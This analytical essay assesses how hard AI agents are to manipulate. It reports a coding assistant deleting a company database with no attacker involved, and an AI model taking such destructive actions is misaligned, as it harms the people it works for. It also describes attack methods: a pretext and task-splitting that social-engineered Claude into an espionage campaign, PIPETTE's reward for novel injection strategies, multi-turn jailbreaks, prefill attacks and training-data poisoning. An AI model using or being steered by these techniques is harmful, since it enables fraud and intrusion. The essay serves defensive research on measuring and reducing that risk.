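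Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. In a shorter account, Anthropic instead says they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so Claude didn't see the whole operation. Anthropic calls this "social engineering" of the model.

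The instructions came from Claude's own users, so training it to ignore planted commands would not have helped here. Real security testers make the same requests, so Claude could not refuse all such work and had to judge whether its users were who they claimed to be. A human specialist might also have believed them, but one who worked on the campaign for days would have had more chances to notice that the clients never seemed to know they were being tested.

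The case shows that a pretext can work on a well-trained model outside a laboratory, but not how often. Anthropic's report is the main source for what happened, and the company published neither the conversations nor a count of the requests that Claude refused. The model has also changed since. Anthropic eventually detected the group from its sustained pattern of activity across many requests, even though each task looked harmless. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them, and it also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks.

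## Why progress is uneven across attacks, products and developers

Developers often make progress by finding a particular attack and building a defense against it, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign. Models therefore tend to resist attacks best where their developers have looked hardest. This probably helps explain why a model's resistance differs between browsers and desktops, and perhaps between languages. Resistance also depends on which harms developers choose to look for and how much inconvenience they think their customers will accept.

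### Many attacks, one trick

Training a model on more successful attacks doesn't always make it harder to attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this by testing two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. (The team, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, is separate from the one that built the SEA fraud benchmark.) Both programs wrote prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and yielded 4,282.

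The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain one copy of the model on each collection. They tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three attacks that neither copy had been trained on. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, and the copy trained on the smaller collection in 27.5%.

The difference, 19 tasks against 11, is suggestive but could be chance. As Help Net Security points out, the tasks were also unusually hard to defend, because the team had picked ones where simple attacks already worked on the unprotected model. In the other three set-ups, the larger collection gave the weaker defence twice, by one task and two tasks, and the stronger defence once, by one task. So the experiment is good evidence that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it makes the defence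 worse.

He and his colleagues think the main problem is repetition. An attacking model rewarded for every success has little incentive to look for a second trick once the first one works. For example, it might tell agent after agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these responded to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it could pass such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on the resulting attacks may learn to resist thousands of versions of a few tricks but remain vulnerable to the rest.

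PIPETTE, the team's remedy, rewards the attacker for finding new tricks. One language model describes how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. Another language model then judges how fully the listed strategies explain each new attack, which gives a score e between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

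r = s(1 − e),

where s is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. An old trick in new words earns almost nothing, and neither does a new trick that fails. The system rebuilds the list at regular intervals, so the attacker can't live off one discovery for long.

This attacker collected 8,299 working injections against Qwen3-4B, more than either rival. The copy trained on them did better than the other two copies, with a worst result of 20.0%, so the size of PISmith's collection was not in itself the problem.

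PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns by having the model practise checking whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether its next action serves the user's request. With both changes, attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks on each of three models. PIPETTE reduced the stronger attack's success rate from 92.5% to 10.0% on one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that already had instruction-hierarchy training.

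These are impressive results for small models, but the attacks came from a small model too, and a better attacker might do much more damage. He and colleagues ran only one round of attack and training, so they couldn't find weaknesses that the retraining had created. They haven't checked the strategy scores against human judgments, and they don't claim that repetition fully explains the original result. In the PIPETTE experiments, the target stayed the same while the attacker learned, so old tricks kept working. Repetition may matter less when attacker and defender train together, as in OpenAI's work with GPT-Red.

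Different developers' models also have different weaknesses. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), researchers tried to talk models out of their answers. Claude 4.5 was particularly likely to give way when told that most people disagreed. GPT models largely withstood that pressure but did worse against emotional appeals and rudeness. Misleading suggestions worked on every model. Ranking these models only on their resistance to peer pressure would therefore give very different results from ranking them only on their resistance to emotional appeals.

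### Weapons before fraud

Developers don't usually say how much they spend on each kind of harm, so we can only compare what they have built and tested. Anthropic built and extensively tested its constitutional classifiers to stop its models from helping with weapons such as nerve agents. Anthropic and OpenAI also use classifiers and monitoring against cyberattacks. Ordinary fraud has received some attention, for example in Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation and in Anthropic's training against injections that sound urgent, but there seems to be much less published work on it. In the SEA tests, every model sent money or gave away information to some of the liars.

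Open models show a similar weakness. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Cisco's security researchers attacked eight of them, manipulation, misinformation and malicious code were among the categories with consistently high success rates. The result for malicious code suggests that only some developers provide the extra protection against cyberattacks.

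Putting weapons first is reasonable, since one success could kill many people. Weapons are also easier to protect against without annoying customers. Few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, but millions write messages asking for money. Suppose that nearly all requests are legitimate. A classifier is then worth using if

s·a·L > f·c,

where s is the share of requests that are attacks, a is the share of attacks it catches, L is the harm each would otherwise do, f is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, and c is the cost of each wrongful block.

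Suppose, using invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is an attack, the classifier catches 90% of attacks, and each wrongful block costs $2. If an attack would do $10,000 of harm, the classifier is worth using even if it blocks up to 45% of legitimate requests. If an attack is a $500 fraud, the classifier is worth using only if it blocks fewer than 2.25% of them. If victims bear nine-tenths of the fraud losses and the developer bears one-tenth, the developer's own threshold falls to 0.225%. The developer may then reasonably conclude that the classifier isn't good enough for it to release, given its own share of the losses.

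Cybersecurity falls in between. A successful attack can do serious damage, but defenders and criminals ask many of the same questions. This is probably why Anthropic's cyber classifiers have blocked more legitimate work than the company wanted. Customers notice an unnecessary refusal immediately but seldom notice an attack that didn't happen, so their complaints push developers towards fixing over-refusal.

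### What protection costs the user

The PIPETTE experiments also measured this trade-off. Besides reinforcement learning, He and colleagues tried teaching models to copy recorded examples of good behaviour. With Llama-8B, another small open model, copying gave better protection against injection. The most effective attack succeeded 15.0% or 20.0% of the time, depending on which program's attacks the model had trained on, compared with 25.0% or 27.5% after reinforcement learning. But with no attack present, the model trained by copying completed only about 16% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.21% before training, a drop few customers would accept.

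Classifiers can be just as disruptive. A detector called PromptGuard cut the success rate of one kind of injection against Qwen3-4B from 46.19% to 0.24%, but it did so by throwing away any document it flagged, including the parts the user needed. Under attack, the protected agent finished 16.19% of its users' tasks, compared with 31.90% for the unprotected one. Another detector, DataSentinel, raised the average time for an office task from 4.4 seconds to 43.8.

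PIPETTE largely avoided these drawbacks. Its version of Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%) and took about as long. Developers who can afford better training can therefore avoid some of the trade-off. But some of it remained in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which finished 97.5% of tasks under adaptive attack without PIPETTE and between 87.5% and 90.0% with it.

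### Products that arrive before their defences

A defence protects users only if a product includes it and somebody turns it on. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026) reviewed 100 agents, including coding tools, browser agents and office assistants. It found that 98% had Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to act on the outside world. Only 11% combined high exposure with strong defences, while 40% had high exposure and weak defences. It also reported that 83% of claimed defences had no public evidence to support them.

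Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* calls the review independent, but Adversa AI, which sells security for AI agents, leads the project. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a series of AI systems collects public documents about each agent and scores it, and people review the results that the systems flag. Nobody attacked the agents as part of the review. The headline figures therefore need to be read with some care.

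The 98% partly reflects which agents the reviewers chose. They left out products that only chat, and required at least two abilities from a list that includes using tools and acting autonomously. They also counted the three dangerous properties regardless of a company's safeguards. An agent with all three could leak data if an injection worked, but the properties don't show how often one would. Neelou and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production. Claude Opus 5 can have all three properties in a browser, and with its safeguards on, it resisted every attack in Anthropic's July tests.

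The 11% could be too high, because an agent needed only 7 of 15 points for the reviewers to call its defences strong. But it could also be too low, because they scored only default settings and capped the points for any control that outsiders couldn't inspect, so a closed product with excellent hidden defences would score badly. The 11% also leaves out the 33% of agents that had strong defences and lower exposure, so 44% of the agents were well defended by the review's own standard.

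The 83% is the share of points awarded for defences that had no support from published research, open code or certification. It doesn't mean the defences failed a test, but the lack of public evidence should still worry a buyer, since a company with good evidence would usually want to publish it.

The review's overall score is less useful. With A for exposure, B for the damage a compromised agent could do and D for defences, it is

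B × (A·D/7 + 5) / (A + 5).

When D is 7, the score equals B. Of two agents with 7 points for defence, the one that could do more damage therefore gets the higher score, even though a higher score is supposed to mean less risk. An agent with a damage rating of 8 would count as "minimal risk" and one with a rating of 2 as "critical risk". Adversa AI designed the score to reward capable agents, but a buyer who took the risk labels literally could choose the more dangerous product. The three headline figures don't depend on this score.

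The review is more convincing on why protection is weak. Many companies ship agents with the safest settings off, or charge extra for them. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed and the least protected. Neelou told Help Net Security that employees often adopt these products themselves, without the checks their company applies to software it buys centrally. Agents adopted this way may also fall outside the company's access controls and monitoring.

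In a Cisco report, most organisations planned to use agents in their business, but only 29% said they were ready to secure them, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*. Each new connection can give attackers a way in that the model's earlier training didn't cover. After developers widely adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, researchers found tampered tools and excessive permissions among the products that used it. One fake email package secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker.

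Past losses also influence what companies fix. Neelou and colleagues found that confirmed attacks on agents had mostly come through compromised connectors, software packages and platforms, while elaborate injection attacks were still mostly laboratory demonstrations. A security team with a limited budget has good reason to deal with the compromised components first, but it may then have few defenses in place when criminals start using the injection attacks.

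### Models that anyone can run

A company that hosts its own model can put a classifier around it, watch for attacks and replace it when it fails. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of that control, because people who run the model themselves can switch off any outside safeguards, leaving only the protections trained into the model. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports a type of attack that drew harmful answers from every open model tested, often more than 95% of the time.

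Chang and colleagues compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker could keep trying. The table shows how often each succeeded. Most of these attacks were jailbreaks.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
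| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average rose from 13.11% to 64.21%. Cisco describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures give a range of about 1.7 to 8.5 times. A second AI model ran the attacks and a third model judged the answers, so some of the scores will be wrong. Cisco used its own security product for the tests and recommends that companies buy such products.

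Chang and colleagues attribute much of the variation to developers' priorities. Meta expected the businesses using Llama to add their own protections, and Mistral said openly that its model had no moderation mechanisms. Google and OpenAI put more emphasis on safety, and their models best resisted attacks spread over several turns. This explanation is plausible, but Google's result supports it only weakly. Gemma-3-1B is far smaller than the Llama and Qwen models in the table, and may have been too limited to follow a long attack or give a useful harmful answer. Gemma also did worse than average against single prompts.

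Closed models can fail in the same way. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) repeated the comparison in May 2026 on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks over several turns succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time. The weakest closed model was therefore almost as easy to jailbreak as the weakest open one had been. The two methods also ranked the models differently, so a developer that works to improve its single-prompt score may be addressing the wrong weakness.

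Openness therefore doesn't explain why a persistent attacker can manipulate a model. It matters more after someone finds the weakness, because the developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer. Each business running an open model has to install the new version or add its own safeguards, and a business without a security team may do neither.

### Uneven protection among people

People are unevenly protected too, for many of the same reasons. A company is likely to give stricter procedures to the clerk who sends large payments than to the receptionist, because it expects to lose money through payments. Criminals respond by looking for less protected targets, as the gang in the hotel refund fraud did when it started with the reservations inbox.

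Much of a person's protection against manipulation comes from their employer, and the same seems to be true of agents. About half of the 11 agents that Neelou and colleagues rated as both highly exposed and well defended came from established business software, which already had access controls and audit records before AI was added. Hardly any of the agents that companies had built from scratch met that standard. An agent that an employee installs on his own may operate outside such controls entirely.

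A clerk who learns about a fraud at work can remember it when a stranger calls her at home. When a company moves a model to another product, the model keeps its training but may lose the classifier, the spending cap and the manager. Protection may also depend more on price for models than for people. Attackers in the IPI benchmark succeeded about twice as often against Luna, one of the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, as against Sol. A small shop that chooses a cheaper model could also be getting weaker resistance to manipulation, and it is less likely to have staff who can make up for it.

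Attackers can also exploit this unevenness by choosing the weakest target. Suppose a company runs ten agents, and a fraud works 1% of the time on nine of them and 30% of the time on the tenth. The average success rate is 3.9%, but a thief who knows which agent is weakest will succeed 30% of the time. With ten human clerks, he would have to find the gullible one by trial and error, and someone might warn the others after an early failure. With agents, he may be able to learn which product to attack from published test results.

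## What evidence would show that the remaining risk has fallen

A company's agents can become harder to manipulate while its losses from manipulation grow, because the agents may encounter more attacks or lose more in each one. In symbols, residual risk is

R = N × p × L.

N is the number of hostile exposures (times an agent encounters an attack) in a given period, p is the chance that an exposure leads to a successful attack, and L is the average harm from each successful attack.

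Suppose a company's agents encounter 10,000 attacks in a year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs $200. The company loses $100,000. The next year, a better model cuts the success rate to 0.5%, but the company has also connected its agents to many more mailboxes and websites, and they encounter 200,000 attacks. Successful attacks double from 500 to 1,000, and the loss doubles to $200,000. The company would have to halve the average loss per successful attack, perhaps with a lower payment cap, to bring the total back to $100,000.

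Whether each customer is safer depends on why exposures rose. Each one's risk has fallen by 90% if the company has twenty times as many customers, but it has doubled if the same customers use their agents for more things.

Most published tests measure only p. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (November 2025) found "important evidence gaps" about how well safeguards work in the real world in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with advisers from 30 countries. They blamed this partly on how fast models change, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data.

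### Repeated attempts on unequal targets

Even p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is easy to misread when attackers can try again. The Decoder reported benchmark results in which single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, or about 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so repeated attempts helped attackers less than the formula predicts.

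Scenarios of unequal difficulty can produce this result. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and work about 7.5% of the time in the other 63%. A single attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time on average. Within 10 attempts, attackers succeed in 34% of scenarios, and within 100 they succeed in 63%, because by then they have broken almost every breakable scenario. These figures nearly match the measured ones. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were unbreakable.

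This benchmark also takes its attempts from a ready-made collection of attacks. An attacker who learned from each failure, as Radware's researchers did with their email, might do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

When difficulty varies this much, the average may not describe any real situation. In Anthropic's desktop tests of Opus 5 without safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded. Attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, so about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. If every attempt had had a 0.54% chance of success, attackers would have broken about nine scenarios.

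A company whose agent performs a task like the vulnerable one should use 7.5% when calculating residual risk, and most others could use a much lower figure. Attackers will look for the vulnerable task. A company can allow for this by calculating N × p × L separately for each kind of task and adding the results.

### What zero successes prove

With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Suppose that attackers could breach a share u of all scenarios of this kind. The chance that a random sample of 129 would include none of those is

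(1 − u)^129.

This equals 5% when u is about 2.3%. If the true share were any higher, a perfect score would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 2.3% the 95% upper bound. The true share may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't establish that. The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection was therefore too optimistic. The result is consistent with an agent that could be vulnerable to about 230 of every 10,000 hostile pages it encounters.

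Ten attempts at one scenario are much less informative than attempts at ten different scenarios, because whatever defeats the first attempt will often defeat the rest. Counting all 1,290 attempts, ten in each of 129 scenarios, would therefore give an upper bound that is too low, about 0.23%. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero with the same safeguards, but they faced the same scenarios, so their results don't enlarge the sample. Showing that attackers can breach fewer than 0.1% of scenarios would take about 3,000 different ones with no breaches.

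The bound also applies only to scenarios like those in the sample. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But the scenarios weren't a random sample of the attacks that customers will face next year, and they covered planted instructions, not lies from someone who deceives the agent over time.

In June, Willison (2026) described another test in which no attack succeeded. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Opus 4.6, and try to get it to leak a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.05%. But they all targeted one assistant with one set of safety rules, so they are weak evidence of how other assistants would fare. Opus 4.6 lost money or sensitive information in more than a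 third of the fraud tasks in the SEA benchmark.

Willison took the result as a sign that developers' training was making injection much harder, which seems right. He still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, since someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The failed attacks also cost Irarrázaval $500 in computing, and Google suspended the account because of all the incoming mail. A calculation of residual risk that counts only successful attacks would leave out these harms.

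### Better evidence about attacks

Passing a test that repeats a fixed set of known attacks is the weakest evidence that risk has fallen, because the model may only have learned to resist those attacks. Failing such a test does reveal a real weakness. Comparing results across benchmarks can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues reported that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, but the much lower rates for Opus 5 come from a different benchmark, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

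Adaptive tests by independent teams are better evidence, because the attackers can respond to the defence and have no product to sell. These tests can still mislead if the attackers aren't good enough, as happened when Anthropic's older automated attacker could no longer break its coding agents. One remedy is for the same team to spend the same effort attacking last year's model. If the team can break the old model but not the new one, the new model's defences are probably the reason. The team should also publish how many hours and attempts it spent and how much computing power it used, so that others can judge how hard it tried and whether an ordinary criminal could do the same.

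Defenders can deter attackers by making attacks unprofitable, so a more useful measure is how much skilled time, computing and money a successful attack takes. Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that safeguards are becoming cheaper to get round relative to the cost of building and maintaining them. Their main example is that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data can make it misbehave in response to certain prompts. This is weak evidence about manipulation because it concerns the corruption of training data and gives the number of documents needed, not the cost of the attack.

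Measures of attacker effort can also mislead when one person works to find an attack and others copy it with almost no effort. A developer might truthfully report that experts took 500 hours to find a working injection, even though anyone could now download it. Researchers should therefore also measure the effort needed per victim once an attack is known, and repeat the measurement as better AI tools make attacks easier to find.

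Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks, test how much effort attacks take in practice. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes another round of the company's one-week blind contest with Gray Swan, which used 11 new scenarios in coding, desktop work and other tool use. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.19%, for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, to 14.29%. It was 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

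At a success rate of 0.19%, contestants needed roughly 530 attempts for each success, compared with seven for the weakest model. If an attempt took ten minutes, each success would take nearly 90 hours of work instead of just over an hour. This conversion is rough because each contestant could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so a trick that worked every time would have counted only once.

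The contest's results also differed from those of Anthropic's automated tests. In the contest, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally resistant overall. In the automated coding test, attacks succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, a more than twentyfold difference. Contestants succeeded only about four times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5 in coding, and they never succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the other tool-use scenarios. The overall success rate in a bounty, as in any other test, depends on which tasks the organisers include.

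The size of the prize for a working attack also matters. If nobody claims $10,000, an attack may be hard to find, or someone may have found one and expect to make more by using it. A company can learn more by raising the prize until someone wins it, and by checking whether the winning amount rises from one model to the next. Even then, a week may not give the most determined attackers enough time.

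### What incident records can show

The most direct evidence would be a fall in the number of successful manipulations per million tasks an agent performs, and in the resulting losses. Suppose a company confirms 40 incidents in 10 million tasks one year and 100 incidents in 100 million the next. The count has risen by 150%, but the rate has fallen from 4 per million to 1. Each task has become safer, though a headline about the count could lead customers to think the opposite.

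Public records don't provide such rates. The largest recent review comes from the security organisation OWASP, which in August 2026 published its latest list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. The list draws on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", according to OWASP (2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account, reports that OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. It also reports that a vote by security practitioners determined three-quarters of each risk's ranking, and the incident data determined the rest.

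The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it wouldn't have made the top ten by incident numbers alone, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* also reports. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk".

That explanation is plausible but untested. The count could also be low because few criminals have tried injection, because victims haven't noticed it, or because the databases record the stolen data but not how the thief got it. Vulnerability databases are also better suited to recording software flaws than cases where a clerk's agent accepted a false claim. The evidence doesn't establish Invicti's claim that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". If a high count is taken as evidence that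 injection is dangerous and a low count as evidence that the defences work, no count could show that practitioners were wrong to rank injection first.

The review is more useful for finding neglected problems. Misinformation ranks near the top in the incident data, although practitioners voted it near the bottom. Companies may therefore be paying too little attention to agents that act on false information, whether or not anyone planted it.

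The review can't show whether manipulation has become rarer. This edition was the first to analyse such a collection of incidents, so it has no earlier count made in the same way, and nobody knows how many uses the incidents came from. OWASP also counts harmful input from an application's own users as prompt injection. The review has no comparable record for people doing the same jobs.

OWASP's quarterly summaries are even less suitable for measuring a trend, because their cases involve different victims and different kinds of failure. The one for the second quarter of 2025 includes research findings as well as attacks, and lists a jailbreak of GPT-4.1 next to a scam that used a fake voice against banks (OWASP, 2025). The summary for the same quarter of 2026 covers what OWASP calls "six selected cases". Another, from early 2026, includes a breach of Mexican government agencies in which the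 attackers used Claude and ChatGPT, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*.

Counts of security advisories have similar problems. Help Net Security cites another OWASP report in which the workflow tool n8n had 57 advisories, Claude Code had 22 and AutoGPT had 15. A popular product whose developers publish every flaw could have more advisories than a dangerous one that nobody has examined. The same report discusses a coding assistant that deleted a company's database in 2025 with no attacker involved. Such failures matter, but they shouldn't count as manipulation.

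Companies could produce much better figures from their own records. They know how many emails their agents read and how many payments those agents make. They could estimate how many attacks go unnoticed by planting harmless test attacks in live traffic. If monitoring detected 80 of 100 successful test attacks, then 40 detected real incidents would suggest a true total of about 50. That estimate would be too low if real attackers were better at hiding than the company's testers.

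New laws may help a little. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents involving the most advanced models, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to Help Net Security. But reports of serious incidents won't show how often agents pay small fraudulent refunds, or how many honest refunds they handle.

### A matched trial of people and agents

Even excellent incident data wouldn't settle whether agents are more gullible than people, because companies give agents and people different work. Settling it would take a trial in which both do the same job. The dark-pattern studies came close, but they tested tricks on shoppers, not fraud against employees.

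Suppose the job is approving refunds for an online shop. Researchers could hire experienced customer-service staff and set up agents based on several models. All of them would have the same customer records, written rules, power to issue refunds and ways of checking a customer's story. Half the people and half the agents would work alone, while the others would have a refund cap and a manager who handled difficult cases. By comparing these four groups, the researchers could separate how well the person or model resists manipulation from how much protection the shop's procedures provide.

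Skilled attackers, some of them using AI, would then try to get refunds they weren't owed. They would have the same number of attempts against each target, perhaps five, and could change their story after each refusal. They should know whether each target was a person or an agent, because real criminals would adapt their approach to the target. Some would hide instructions in text that only an agent could read. The researchers should include those attacks, since agents face them at work, but report them separately from lies that could fool a person or an agent.

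Most of the requests should be honest, and some of the honest ones should be strange. If half were fraudulent, the staff would soon become suspicious of everyone. The staff would agree beforehand that some requests might be tests, as employees at many companies already do with simulated phishing, but they wouldn't know which ones.

The researchers should count wrongly refused requests as well as losses to fraud. Suppose each group handles 1,000 requests, of which 20 are frauds worth $500 each, and each wrongful refusal costs the shop $20 in lost business. The people fall for four frauds and refuse ten honest customers, which costs $2,200. The agents fall for only one fraud but refuse 100 honest customers, which costs $2,500. The shop is therefore better off with people, even though the agents are harder to fool. The researchers should also count the cost of the manager's time, because otherwise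 an agent could score well by referring every request to the manager.

The trial would need about 430 independent attacks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If each clerk faced ten attacks, and some clerks were much more trusting than others, the number could roughly double. Adding more copies of the same agent wouldn't help much, because an attack that fools one copy may fool them all.

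Researchers could measure that shared weakness directly. Whenever an attack worked, they would try it unchanged on new clerks and on new copies of the agent. If it fooled 10% of the clerks and 90% of the copies, the agents could be far more dangerous, even if the first clerk and the first agent had been equally hard to fool.

Such a trial would estimate p and part of L, but not N, which depends on how many criminals attack each kind of worker and how many messages each handles. The researchers would have to repeat the trial with new models and new attacks, since both change within months.

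### Results that would count against each view

The optimists expect training and greater intelligence to make models at least as hard to manipulate as people. A single bad result wouldn't refute them, because OpenAI's forecast has no date. But it would count heavily against them if several generations of models improved on their developers' own tests without improving relative to people in matched trials. So would evidence that models resist fraud only by turning away more honest customers, or that attackers' costs don't rise as developers do more training.

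The sceptics' claim that models are far more gullible than people would be hard to defend if agents working alone fell for no more frauds than people working alone, and refused honest requests no more often. The result would be convincing only if the tests included planted instructions and attackers who adapt, and if other teams got the same result. If successful attacks also worked no more widely across copies of an agent than across different people, the argument that one message can defeat every copy would be weaker.

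No number of failed attacks can disprove Schneier's claim that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", because the next attack might work. But a company can accept the claim and still conclude from good evidence that its own risk is low.

People who favour limiting what an agent can do predict that limits will reduce losses even when the model is deceived. Evidence against this prediction would be that the groups with caps and managers lost nearly as much as the groups without. That could happen if attackers regularly found flaws in the software that enforces the limits, or if most of the losses came from actions within the limits, such as thousands of small refunds to liars. The case for limits would also be weaker if they stopped fraud in the trial but were so inconvenient that most businesses switched them off. If a future agent lost no more without limits than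 with them, in a trial large enough to include rare but costly attacks, the limits would be hindering useful work without making anyone safer.
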